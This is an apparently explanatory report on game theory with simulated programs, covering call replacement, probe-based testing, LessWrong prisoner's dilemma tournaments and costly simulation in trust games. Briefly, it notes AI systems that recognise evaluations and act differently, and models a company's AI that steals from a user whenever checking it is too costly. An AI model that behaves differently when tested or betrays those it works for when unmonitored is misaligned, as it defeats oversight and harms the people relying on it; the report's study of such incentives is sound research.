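- Whenever anything in this run requests the move that p makes against q, it receives m immediately, and p does not run. This includes requests from simulations that q has started.
- Everything else works normally, including q's random draws and any programs it runs other than p.

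Ana wants to know the probability c that q[C] is C and the probability d that q[D] is C. Neither definition assumes anything false, because "if I cooperated" and "if I defected" specify simulations, q[C] and q[D], that Ana's program can actually run.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, developed a general theory of conditionals along these lines. To evaluate "if A were true, B would be true", they run a program while holding A fixed, ignore any step that would overwrite it, and check whether B holds when the program stops. Formally, they fix cells in a computer's memory, much as in Filan's suggestion. They also point out that you can do this with a program available only as a black box, by controlling its inputs. With call replacement, the input you control is the answers that Ben's program gets about Ana's.

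The definition doesn't guarantee a result, because if Ben's program loops forever without calling any program, so does q[m]. Ibeling and Icard prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a run with some values held fixed will end in a given result.

Cooper and colleagues use a related device in their construction. They define a special call that runs a program and returns its move, unless the program has read its private random numbers, in which case the call returns a marker. The call checks for reading because no algorithm can decide in general whether the move depends on those numbers, whereas a simulator can easily record whether the program read them. This device differs from call replacement in that it changes what comes out of a simulated program rather than what goes in.

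When code is hidden, Ben's program can get information about Ana's only by running it, so fixing the answers it returns fixes everything about her program that could affect his program's move. This isn't true when code is visible. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. CliqueBot makes no calls, so Ben's copy cooperates under both fixed answers, and c and d are both 1. These values wrongly suggest that Ben's program would still cooperate if Ana's defected. Ana can't make her program defect without changing its text, and Ben's program would then defect too.

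Demski and Garrabrant observe that questions about alternative actions look easy from outside a decision problem, because whoever writes the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can put different agents in the same place. An agent inside the world has to make this separation itself. In a pure simulation game, the rules already provide it. Ben's program is the rest of the world, and its call to Ana's program is the place where the agent goes.

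If code is hidden and Ben's program can use Ana's only in their own match, it can't distinguish DefectBot from Ana's program with the answers fixed at D, so it gives the same result against both. The results can differ if the rules let Ben's program run Ana's against other programs. Suppose Ben submits rung 1 of the ladder, which cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and Ana's program does cooperate with CooperateBot. Ben's program defects against DefectBot, but q[D] as defined above is C, because Ben's program runs Ana's against CooperateBot and that call keeps its true answer. This is the right result if Ana wants to know what would happen if she changed her move in this match alone. A program that cooperated with CooperateBot but defected against rung 1 would earn 4 here.

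Oesterheld's phrase "every instance of your calls to me" fits a broader rule that would also set the answers about matches with other programs. Under that rule, rung 1 returns D, as it does against DefectBot.

### Picking the better reply

Suppose Ana submits a program that finds both numbers and picks the better reply. Call it Comparer:

```
Comparer (opponent):
    c = opponent's chance of cooperating if its calls to me return C
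    d = opponent's chance of cooperating if its calls to me return D
    if 3c > 3d + 1:  return C
    otherwise:       return D
```

Cooperating earns Ana 3c on average, and defecting earns her 3d + 1. Comparer therefore cooperates when c exceeds d by more than 1/3. The table shows the result for several programs that Ben might submit, with ε = 0.1 where it applies.

| Ben's program | c | d | Ana's payoff from C | Ana's payoff from D | Comparer's move |
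|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | D |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.3 | C |
| The same, but forgiving half of all defections | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 2.65 | C |
| Contrarian (does the opposite of what it sees) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | D |

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates when its calls return C. When they return D, it cooperates only in the 10% of cases where it doesn't make a call. Comparer therefore earns 4 against CooperateBot and cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. In the real match, Ben's FairBot runs Comparer, which performs the same test and returns C, so Ben's program cooperates too.

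The tests are also short. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.1 make nine further calls on average, but when the answers are fixed, Ben's FairBot makes at most one call and then stops. Comparer can therefore repeat the tests, which helps when a run returns only a move and not a probability. If Comparer ran Ben's FairBot once with each answer, it would get two Cs 10% of the time and mistake FairBot for CooperateBot. With ten runs for the D answer, the mistake would require at least seven of them to return C, which happens about once in 110,000 tests. The extra runs don't stop Comparer from halting, because none of them starts a new chain of simulations.

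A more serious problem is that Ben can exploit Comparer. Suppose his program calls Ana's, defects if the answer is D, and cooperates only 35% of the time if the answer is C. Then c is 0.35 and d is 0. Cooperating earns Ana 1.05 and defecting earns her 1, so Comparer cooperates. Ben earns 3.65, of which 3 comes from her cooperation and 0.65 from his own defections. Comparer chooses the best response to Ben's pattern of replies, taking that pattern as given, so Ben can design it in his favour. The ε-grounded FairBot copies Ben's behaviour instead, and the same program would earn him only about 1.39 against it. Comparer and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, but they are not a program equilibrium, because Ben would gain by switching to the program described here.

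### When Comparer meets Comparer

Suppose both players submit Comparer. Ana's copy tests Ben's by running it with fixed answers. During this run, Ben's copy tries to test Ana's by requesting two runs of her program, one with its calls returning C and one with its calls returning D. These requests are for the move that p would make under altered conditions. The definition of q[m] covers only requests for the move that p makes in the match, so it doesn't specify whether Ana's copy should answer these requests with the fixed move too.

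If the fixed move answers these requests as well, the tests end immediately:

| Answer fixed by Ana's copy | What Ben's copy gets when testing C | What it gets when testing D | Ana's program looks like | Ben's copy returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | CooperateBot | D |
| D | D | D | DefectBot | D |

Ben's copy gets the same result from both of its tests, whichever answer Ana's copy fixes. Ana's program appears to ignore what Ben's program does, so Ben's copy defects. Ana's copy finds that Ben's copy defects under both answers, so it defects too. Ben's real program also defects, and each player earns 1.

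Alternatively, Ana's copy could answer only ordinary calls and let the tests run. Then each test of Comparer starts two more, each of which starts another two, and none of them ever returns a move. Cooperating blindly with probability ε, as the ε-grounded FairBot does, doesn't help much. Each run still starts nearly two more on average, so with ε = 0.1 the whole tree of runs ends at most 11% of the time.

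Halting is not the only difficulty. Suppose the organiser stopped the tests at some depth and had the copy at the bottom cooperate. The copy above it would get C from both tests and defect. The next copy up would get D from both tests and also defect, as would every copy above that. Both tests give the same result at every level because Comparer only runs tests and never makes an ordinary call, so changing the answers to its calls can't change its move.

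### Editing the calls out of the code

The August 2026 post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tried a similar idea in a game with visible code. It calls a program "nice" if the program won't exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. Its NiceProbeInspector takes the opponent's source code, replaces the opponent's calls to NiceProbeInspector with the value C, and analyses whether the edited program can still return D. If it can't, NiceProbeInspector cooperates. The idea is that a nice program defects only when a simulation has returned D, so it can't return D if every simulation returns C.

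This works on the ε-grounded FairBot. After the edit, FairBot returns C whether or not its first random draw makes it cooperate blindly, and it has no simulations left to analyse. Unlike Comparer, NiceProbeInspector never tries the answer D, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

The post then describes AntiNiceProbeInspector, a program that defeats the first version of this edit. It runs its opponent against DefectBot, cooperates if the result is C, and otherwise defects. In a real match, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so AntiNiceProbeInspector defects too. But the edit replaces that call with C as well, which makes AntiNiceProbeInspector look nice, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates with it and earns 0. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* fixes this by replacing only the calls about the match between the two programs, as in the definition of q[m].

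Editing the code also requires finding the calls to the opponent. A program could give its opponent a second name and call it by that name, so the post would forbid programs from renaming or copying their opponents. A pure simulation game doesn't need this rule because every run goes through the simulator, which can recognise Ana's program whatever name Ben's program uses for it.

Even with these repairs, two copies of NiceProbeInspector defect against each other. NiceProbeInspector only inspects an edited version of its opponent's code and never calls the opponent, so there is no call to replace. The analyser can't determine what the remaining code will do, so NiceProbeInspector defects by default. The edit could also replace the results of inspections with C, but that would create a new loophole. A hostile program could rewrite its opponent's code to "return D", inspect the rewritten version,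 and cooperate only if the inspection returned C. In real play the inspection would never return C, so the program would always defect, but after the edit it would look nice.

Comparer and NiceProbeInspector both use an altered run to decide to cooperate. A program can instead use an altered run only to rule out cooperation. Suppose Ana takes the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 and adds a step before its ordinary simulation, in which it runs the opponent ten times with all answers about Ana's program fixed at D, including the results of tests. If the opponent cooperates in at least seven of those runs, Ana's program defects.

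CooperateBot triggers this step, so Ana usually earns 4 against it. A copy of her program doesn't trigger it. During Ana's tests, Ben's copy gets D from both its own tests and its ordinary simulation, so it returns D except when it cooperates blindly. Ana's program then runs an ordinary simulation, as a FairBot would, and the two copies cooperate apart from very rare errors in the tests. Checking two things about an opponent doesn't produce the exploding tree of simulations that Filan had expected, because the altered runs end without starting new ones.

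Ben can't exploit this program the way he could exploit Comparer. It cooperates only either blindly or after an ordinary simulation of Ben's program has returned C, so he can earn at most 3, the same maximum as against the ε-grounded FairBot. But it does badly against rung 1 of the ladder, which defects against any program that defects against CooperateBot.

### Simulated moves, real moves and policies

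Call replacement measures how Ben's program responds to a move it sees in a simulation. Ben's program never sees Ana's real move, because the two programs move independently. Suppose Ben submits the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, and both programs currently cooperate. If only Ana's real move changed to D, Ben's program would still cooperate and she would earn 4. If only the simulated answers changed to D, his program would cooperate 10% of the time, and Ana, still cooperating, would earn 0.3. If both changed, she would earn 1.3. Comparer uses the 1.3 figure because a program that can't tell a simulation from the real match can't be written to act differently in the two.

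If Ana learned from random experiments, she would get the wrong one of these figures. Suppose her program cooperates with Ben's FairBot but defects at random 1% of the time. When Ben's program simulates hers, the simulated copy makes its own random draws, so Ben's program cooperates 99.1% of the time whichever move her program makes in the real match. Ana would see an average payoff of 3.97 from defecting and 2.97 from cooperating. But if she therefore rewrote her program to defect every time, she would earn only 1.3.

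Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or may dismiss it as an anomaly. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant who stole habitually, because the interviewer responds to the applicant's policy rather than to one act.

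Fixed answers can represent always cooperating or always defecting in this match, but not policies that randomise. Suppose Ben's program runs Ana's twice and cooperates only if the two answers differ. If every answer is fixed at C, or every answer at D, the two never differ, so c and d are both 0 and Comparer defects for a payoff of 1. But if Ana's program cooperated at random half the time, the two answers would differ half the time. Ana would then get an average of 1.5 from Ben's cooperation and 0.5 from her own defections, for a total of 2.

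Even a correct fixed answer can change the result, because it arrives sooner than the real one would. Ibeling and Icard give an example with three neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each look once to see whether the other was already helping, find that nobody was, and both set off. But if you fix from the start that Bea helps, as she would have anyway, Cam sees her already helping and stays at home.

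BudgetBot, which defects if its simulation of the opponent takes more than a second, causes the same problem in a program game. In Comparer's tests, BudgetBot cooperates at once when its simulation call is answered with C and defects when it is answered with D, so Comparer cooperates with it. In the real match, BudgetBot has to run Comparer, including those tests. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and Ana earns 0, even though Comparer would have returned C.

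## How can a program test an opponent it cannot read, and how do tests fail?

Call replacement tests an opponent by controlling the answers it receives. A simpler test is to run the opponent against a probe program. Even if Ana's program can't read Ben's, it can run Ben's program against a built-in copy of CooperateBot and check which move Ben's program makes.

JusticeBot, a sample program from a tournament in 2014, does only this. It runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. Several people have come up with the same program. It is rung 1 of the ladder, Duclaux and colleagues call it TitForTatBot, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls it NiceProbeSimulator. Duclaux and colleagues also analyse three programs from a 2013 tournament:

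- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of the result.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. It tests the others against CooperateBot and then against the plain copier, and cooperates with those that cooperate in at least one of these tests.

The table shows how three of these programs play, with the row program's move first.

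| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | JusticeBot | OBot | EBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JusticeBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, D | D, C |
| **OBot** | C, C | D, D | D, C | D, D | D, C |
| **EBot** | D, C | D, D | C, D | C, D | C, C |

These matches all finish after a few calls, with no need for random draws.

DBot and EBot both do badly against some opponents. DBot earns 4 against CooperateBot but also lets DefectBot earn 4. DefectBot defects against DefectBot, so it passes DBot's test for opponents that can't be exploited, and DBot cooperates with it. EBot earns 0 against JusticeBot. Its tests show that JusticeBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates. JusticeBot's test shows that EBot defects against CooperateBot, so JusticeBot defects. These test results were accurate, but they showed how each program plays against CooperateBot or DefectBot, not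 how EBot and JusticeBot play against each other.

This also makes cooperation between such programs unstable. Two JusticeBots cooperate, but Ben could earn 4 by switching to OBot. Two EBots also cooperate, but Ben could earn 4 by switching to JusticeBot. Duclaux and colleagues put these four programs in a library with CooperateBot, DefectBot and two programs that search for proofs, and computed all the equilibria. In their main analysis, only one equilibrium has some cooperation without any proof search. In this equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both programs cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each player averages 2.5 with the payoffs used here.

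Even that equilibrium depends on the library being so small. Suppose Ben could also submit a program that cooperates with the plain copier and defects against every other program. This program would pass EBot's last test, so Ben would earn 4 against EBot. With 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against OBot, he would average 3.

### How an opponent recognises a probe

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes AntiNiceProbeSimulator, a program written to beat JusticeBot. It runs its opponent with an empty value in place of a program to play against. CooperateBot returns C without using this value, and AntiNiceProbeSimulator cooperates with it. JusticeBot crashes when it tries to run the empty value as a program, and AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects whenever its opponent crashes. So if Ana submits JusticeBot, her test returns C and her program cooperates, but AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects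 in the real match and she earns 0.

A pure simulation game might not let a program pass an empty value to the simulator, but OBot gets the same result with two ordinary probes, without reading any code. It cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, and it defects against JusticeBot because JusticeBot defects against DefectBot.

The post concludes that an opponent can always spot a test that uses a naive strategy, meaning one that ignores who it is playing. Blocking one way of spotting the test therefore doesn't help. Ana could choose a less obvious probe, such as a program that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with everybody else, but Ben could then look for some other match in which the probe and Ana's program behave differently.

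Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player could submit and any move, some other program looks the same to the opponent but makes that move in the real match. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program rather than choosing one at random, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

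Suppose each program can observe only how its opponent plays against two probes, CooperateBot and DefectBot. For any program of Ben's that cooperates with Ana's, he can write another that plays the same way against both probes but defects against hers. Ana's program gets the same test results, so it makes the same move, and Ben gains 1. Adding a hundred more probes changes nothing if Ben's program can still distinguish them all from Ana's. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters bad behaviour only if a program can't tell a test from the real interaction, and they mention AI systems that recognise evaluations as an example of the same problem.

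The ε-grounded FairBot meets this condition because it simulates Ben's program against FairBot, the same opponent that Ben's program faces in the real match. AntiNiceProbeSimulator gains little from its trick here. Given an empty value as its opponent, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 blindly returns C 5% of the time and crashes otherwise. AntiNiceProbeSimulator therefore defects 95% of the time, both in FairBot's simulation and in the match. It would earn Ben about 1.24, compared with 4 against JusticeBot.

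### Adding a probe to a FairBot

Ana could try to combine the two kinds of test. Her program would use a probe to find opponents that cooperate with anybody, and treat everyone else as an ε-grounded FairBot does. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld mentioned PrudentBot, which does something similar with proofs and defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot.

A carelessly designed simulation test can make a program defect against its own copy. Suppose Ana's program cooperates blindly with probability ε = 0.05. Otherwise, it runs the opponent once against DefectBot and defects if the result is C. If the result is D, it runs the opponent against itself and copies the move. The program usually earns 4 against CooperateBot. But a copy of Ana's program also cooperates blindly 5% of the time, even against DefectBot. When this happens during a test, Ana's program treats the copy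 as exploitable and defects.

An error rate of 5% may sound harmless, but every program in the chain of simulations runs its own test. A false alarm at any layer produces a D, and the layers above it copy that D. Let δ be the probability of a false alarm in one test, and x the probability that the program cooperates with its copy. Then

x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − δ)x, which gives x = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)δ)

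With a single run per test, δ equals ε, and x is only about 51%. x is high only if false alarms are much rarer than the blind cooperation that ends the chain. If Ana's program runs the opponent against DefectBot three times and defects only if all three runs return C, δ falls to 0.000125 and x rises to 99.8%.

Oesterheld called PrudentBot's check hacky. He found it natural to assume that an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot isn't strategic, but said this is quite different from asking whether your own defection would make the opponent defect. One could also check for opponents that never look at who they are playing. He thought anyone trying to win a tournament should consider many such checks, although they feel like tricks.

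### Is it a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot?

These checks are worth having only if a program should exploit CooperateBot. Filan found it "pretty sad" that the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't exploit it.

Oesterheld replied that whether to cooperate with a CooperateBot depends on where your opponents come from. If most of them are inanimate objects, and one is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, you don't want to cooperate with the rock. But if you know that Oesterheld wrote the opposing program, he may have submitted a plain CooperateBot by mistake, or he may have drawn the program from the ladder, where the next rung up is JusticeBot.

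Suppose Ana adds a reliable check for CooperateBot to an ε-grounded FairBot with a very small ε, so that her program defects against CooperateBot. She gains about 1 each time she meets CooperateBot. But JusticeBot, which used to cooperate with her program, now defects because her program defects against CooperateBot. Her program copies JusticeBot's defection, and Ana gets about 1 instead of 3. The check therefore raises her average payoff if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as JusticeBots. If 10% of opponents were CooperateBots and 1% were JusticeBots, Ana would gain an average of about 0.10 per match from the first group and lose about 0.02 from the second.

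Filan objected that this makes it very important which things you regard as agents, and that there are many more non-agents, such as water bottles, than agents. Oesterheld said you would have to ask whether anybody had reason to simulate how you treat the bottle and act on the result, which seems unlikely. Filan answered that people did design the bottle by thinking about how others would use it, though they didn't make the bottle itself respond.

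Filan and Oesterheld largely agreed about actual tournaments. Filan observed that people submit bad programs, perhaps because the prizes are small, and that you want to exploit those programs. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, while very few sensibly test how their opponent treats CooperateBot, so in a tournament he would mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. He also imagined a tournament in which each program learns who wrote its opponent. A program could then be careful with an expert's CooperateBot and exploit one from somebody who didn't understand the game.

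Filan also saw a drawback in having a program check whether a strategist wrote its opponent before deciding whether to act like FairBot or DefectBot. The check makes the program more complicated. Different authors will write it differently, and one of them may get it wrong. He thought this would do less harm among programs that simulate each other than among programs that must prove things about each other, because a longer program is harder to prove things about.

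In a repeated game, a player can test its opponent by defecting. Filan suggested defecting at random moments, playing tit for tat if the opponent punishes the defection, and being slightly more forgiving than usual in case the opponent is running the same test.

### A tournament with visible code

Two tournaments on the forum LessWrong provide some evidence on these questions. In 2013, programs written in Scheme played a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, with full access to the opponent's code. Three of the 21 entries always cooperated.

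The top three entries ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. They scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and the winner defected about 80% of the time. The elaborate entries were mostly designed to play each other, and they did little to exploit the many simple programs. The last-place entry searched its opponent's code for words such as "eval" and "quine". It would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contains none of them.

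Luck also played a large part, because many entries used random numbers and each pair met only once. Someone later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The original winner fell to third place with an average of 34.95, and the other two random programs dropped to about 32.

The new leader averaged 37.08. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots, giving up the extra profit from exploiting them, and defected against everyone else. An opponent that simulated it against CooperateBot would therefore see it cooperate. Its author expected opponents that simulated it against other programs to discover that it defects, so it waited nine seconds before defecting. The delay was meant to push those opponents past the ten-second limit, so that they would score nothing.

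### A tournament with hidden code

The 2014 tournament was closer to a pure simulation game. Programs written in Haskell could run their opponents but not read them. Each match had 100 rounds, and a program had five seconds to choose each move. A program could also choose the starting conditions of a simulation. For example, in round 40 it could invent a history in which it had just defected and see how its opponent would play in round 41.

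Two programs that both cooperated earned 3 points each per round, and two that both defected earned 1 each. A lone defector earned 5, rather than the 4 used elsewhere in this report, and a lone cooperator earned 0. Every program played every other program, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated this whole process 1,000 times with the 11 entries.

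CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, they tied for first with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, and in five more only the two of them tied for first. TatForTit won the remaining 32.

The three leaders used much the same strategy. They simulated the rest of the match to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and usually defected if it wouldn't. CheeseBot also probed its opponent by running it against DefectBot, and defected against any opponent that cooperated there.

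DavidMonRoBot tested whether its opponent used simulation by running that opponent against TimeoutBot, a program that uses up the available time. An opponent that didn't simulate returned a move quickly, while one that tried to simulate TimeoutBot got stuck. DavidMonRoBot played ordinary tit for tat against opponents that got stuck. Against the others, it looked several rounds ahead for the most profitable sequence of moves.

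The mutual simulation could not run forever because each simulation started one round later than the last, and the game ended after round 100. A program in round 60 that simulates the next round starts its opponent in round 61, that opponent may simulate round 62, and so on. The number of simulations could still grow exponentially if every program looked at two possible futures. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot looked at one future after cooperating and one after defecting. But it always defected once either player had defected, so when it simulated its own copy, the copy in the second future defected without simulating anything further.

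A known last round usually undermines cooperation, but here a program could foresee a defection in round 100 and punish it in advance. CheeseBot's author gave a simple strategy that does this:

- Defect if either player has ever defected.
- In round 98, simulate the opponent in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then. Defect if it defects in either round or if the simulation takes too long.
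- Otherwise, cooperate.

Two programs with this strategy cooperate in all 100 rounds and get 300 points each. Suppose Ben's program is written to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which would earn 302 points against ordinary tit for tat. Ana's program detects this in round 98 and defects from then on. Ben has 291 points after 97 rounds and can add at most three more. If his program instead defects in round 98, it gains 2 points in that round but loses 4 over the last two, for a total of 298. The test works because the simulated opponent receives the same history it would receive in the real match.

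Simulating future rounds could also lead to mutual defection. SimpleTFTseerBot began each match by simulating its opponent's move in the last round, then copied that move. When SimpleTFTseerBot reached the last round, it simulated nothing, so DavidMonRoBot judged it exploitable and defected there. SimpleTFTseerBot therefore predicted a defection in round 100 and defected from round 1. Each program scored roughly 100 points instead of 300, because of a defection that would have gained DavidMonRoBot only 2 points.

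TatForTit's wins show how the elimination format changed the game. Against CheeseBot, TatForTit cooperated for 97 rounds and then defected. Both programs defected in the last two rounds, so TatForTit scored 298 and CheeseBot 293. Compared with full cooperation, TatForTit lost 2 points and CheeseBot lost 7, which was enough to eliminate CheeseBot. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, players care only about their own payoffs, so they would have no reason to give up points to lower an opponent's score.

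The 1,000 repetitions are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be, because most of the programs were deterministic and played nearly the same matches every time. Simulation may also have mattered less than the ranking suggests. SimHatingTitForTat, which simulated nothing, had the second-highest average score in the first stage. Pip, which used almost 500 lines of code to classify its opponents by simulation, was eliminated in that stage in every repetition.

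The tournament also provides little evidence about whether to exploit CooperateBot, because nobody entered one, though some participants had expected the organiser to include the sample programs. Only three entries did not trigger DavidMonRoBot's test for simulation, and its author concluded that plain tit for tat would have done about as well. Comparing the results with 2013 does not isolate the effect of hiding the code, because the 2014 programs played 100 rounds and could build cooperation from past moves alone.

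### A fault in the simulator

Before the 2014 tournament, a participant wrote TrollBot to check how another program would handle it. TrollBot ran its opponent against the plain copier and played the opposite of the opponent's move, or cooperated if the run took more than ten milliseconds. In trials with the sample programs, it averaged 1,575 points in the first stage, close to DefectBot's 1,604 and more than 100 points ahead of ordinary tit for tat. The participant couldn't explain why such a silly program did so well.

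Much of the answer lay in its matches against a sample program called SmarterMirrorBot, which TrollBot always won by 500 to 0. They should have cooperated and scored 300 each. SmarterMirrorBot also simulated its opponent with a ten-millisecond limit, and cooperated if time ran out. The trouble came from putting one time limit inside another:

1. TrollBot ran SmarterMirrorBot against the plain copier and started a timer.
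2. Inside that run, SmarterMirrorBot ran the plain copier against another plain copier and started its own timer. This run would never finish.
3. TrollBot's timer expired first and sent a signal to stop the whole simulation.
4. The code for SmarterMirrorBot's timer caught the signal and treated it as its own. It stopped only the inner run.
5. SmarterMirrorBot concluded that its simulation had timed out, and returned C.
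6. TrollBot received this C instead of a message that time had run out, so it defected.

The real SmarterMirrorBot cooperated in every round, and TrollBot earned 5 points each time. A participant found the fault and proposed a fix, but even with that fix, the result could depend on which of two timers finished first.

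## What happens when only one player can simulate, or simulating has a price?

In every game so far, both programs could run each other, and runs took time but were free. Much of the trouble came from simulations nested inside simulations. If only Ana can simulate, this nesting can't happen, because Ben's program never starts a simulation of its own. But if Ana has to pay to simulate and expects Ben to cooperate anyway, she would rather save the money. If Ben expects her to do that, he may not cooperate.

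Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, work out where this reasoning ends. They start with any two-player game in which both players move at the same time, and give Ana one extra option, which is to simulate. Simulating costs her c and tells her which move Ben is about to make. She then plays whatever reply is best for her:

Ana's payoff from simulating, if Ben plays b = her payoff from the best reply to b − c

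Ben gets the payoff that results from that reply. Kovařík and colleagues call the original game with this extra option the simulation game. The simulation always predicts Ben's move correctly, even when his program draws it at random, and Ben can't react to whether Ana has simulated. They acknowledge that these conditions are hard to meet in practice. For example, Ben might show Ana one program and submit another.

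The assumption that Ana plays her best reply makes simulation useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is her best reply to both of Ben's moves, so if she simulated him she would lose c and then defect anyway. The ε-grounded FairBot achieves cooperation by copying a C even though a D would earn 1 more. It can do this because Ana has committed herself to a program, which she has not done in the simulation game. Simulation can therefore help only in games where Ana wants to reward good behaviour once she has seen it.

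### A trust game with a price

Suppose Ana can trust Ben or walk away. If she walks away, both get 0. If she trusts him, he can cooperate, in which case each gets 1, or betray her, in which case she gets −1 and he gets 2. The table also includes Ana's option to simulate Ben, then trust him if he is going to cooperate and walk away if he isn't.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana trusts blindly** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
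| **Ana walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana simulates** | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

Without the last row, Ana always walks away in equilibrium. If she trusted Ben at all, he would do best by always betraying her, so she would do better to walk away.

When c is below 1/2, the last row adds an equilibrium in which Ana sometimes trusts blindly and otherwise simulates, while Ben usually cooperates. Let q be the probability that Ben cooperates, and t the probability that Ana trusts blindly. A player randomises between two options only if both give the same expected payoff, so there is one condition for each player.

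- For Ana, blind trust pays q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and simulating pays q − c. These are equal when q = 1 − c.
- For Ben, cooperating always pays 1, and betraying pays 2t, because it succeeds only if Ana trusts blindly. These are equal when t = 1/2.

So Ben cooperates with probability 1 − c, and half the time Ana trusts him without simulating. On average, she gets 1 − 2c and he gets 1. Her payoff is positive as long as c is below 1/2, so she has no reason to walk away without simulating.

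| Price c | Ben betrays | Ana simulates | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | at least 50% | never | 0 | 0 |

Ben still betrays Ana sometimes, even when simulating him barely reduces her payoff. If he never betrayed her, she would have no reason to give up even 0.01 to check on him. She would always trust him without checking, and he would then do better to betray her. Ben has to betray her just often enough to make checking worthwhile. When c is 0.1, she catches him 5% of the time and he gets away with it another 5%.

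Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that in any equilibrium where Ana simulates sometimes but not always, c equals the value of information, which is the amount she would gain on average by knowing Ben's move before choosing hers. In the trust game, knowing Ben's move saves her 1 whenever he would have betrayed her, so the value is 1 − q as long as q is at least 1/2. The value never exceeds 1/2, so she doesn't simulate when c is above 1/2.

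In the table, Ana simulates 50% of the time at every price below 1/2. How often she simulates has to keep Ben indifferent, so it depends on how tempted he is and not on the price, which doesn't affect his payoffs. In the paper's example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company earn $25,000 each. If it steals, the company takes $150,000, six times as much as it earns honestly. Simulating the AI costs $7,000. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six, the AI steals 7% of the time, and Alice still comes out $16,250 ahead on average.

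The old equilibrium, in which Ben always betrays and Ana always walks away, still exists, because Ana gains nothing by paying to see a move she already knows. The players may therefore still end up with nothing, even though simulation makes the better outcome possible.

A subsidy would rule this out. If somebody paid Ana to simulate, so that c was negative, she would do it every time. Ben would in effect be moving first, with Ana seeing his move, so he would cooperate. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would work in practice, because Ana would be tempted to do a sloppy analysis and keep some of the money.

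### Nobody pays to see a predictable move

Economists had already studied this problem without programs. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, considered games in which one player moves first and the other can pay to see the move. Moving first can be an advantage if the second player sees the move and has to adapt to it. Várdy found that even a small price removes this advantage in equilibria where nobody randomises, but that it returns in equilibria where players do, if the price is low enough. The trust game fits this pattern, since its good equilibrium depends on both players randomising.

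Some games don't have such an equilibrium. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) gives the example of two pressure groups that spend money on lobbying to win a favourable law. The first group chooses how much to spend, and the second can pay to find out the amount. In their model, the first group always has a single best amount, so it never randomises. The second group can work out this amount for itself, so it never pays for the information, however low the price. The result is the same as if both groups had chosen at the same time. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found the same in several standard models of competition between firms.

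Observation can become worthwhile again when outcomes depend partly on luck. In a long jump competition, the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped, which depends partly on chance. The second jumper couldn't work out that distance by reasoning about the first jumper's effort, so seeing it is worth a small price. Mistakes can have a similar effect to luck. Morgan and Várdy found that the first mover's advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational.

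### Who gains from simulation?

In the trust game, both players gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of games they call generalised trust games. A game belongs to this class if, were Ben able to openly commit to one move before Ana chose hers, his best commitment would always leave both players strictly better off than every equilibrium of the original game. The theorem also requires that whenever Ana has several equally good replies to a move, they all give Ben the same payoff. Under these conditions, if simulating reduces Ana's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than in any original equilibrium.

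The small trust game meets both conditions. Ben would commit to cooperating, which gives each player 1 instead of 0, and Ana has only one best reply to each of his moves.

In other games, the option to simulate can hurt the player who has it. In this game, Ana chooses the row and Ben the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

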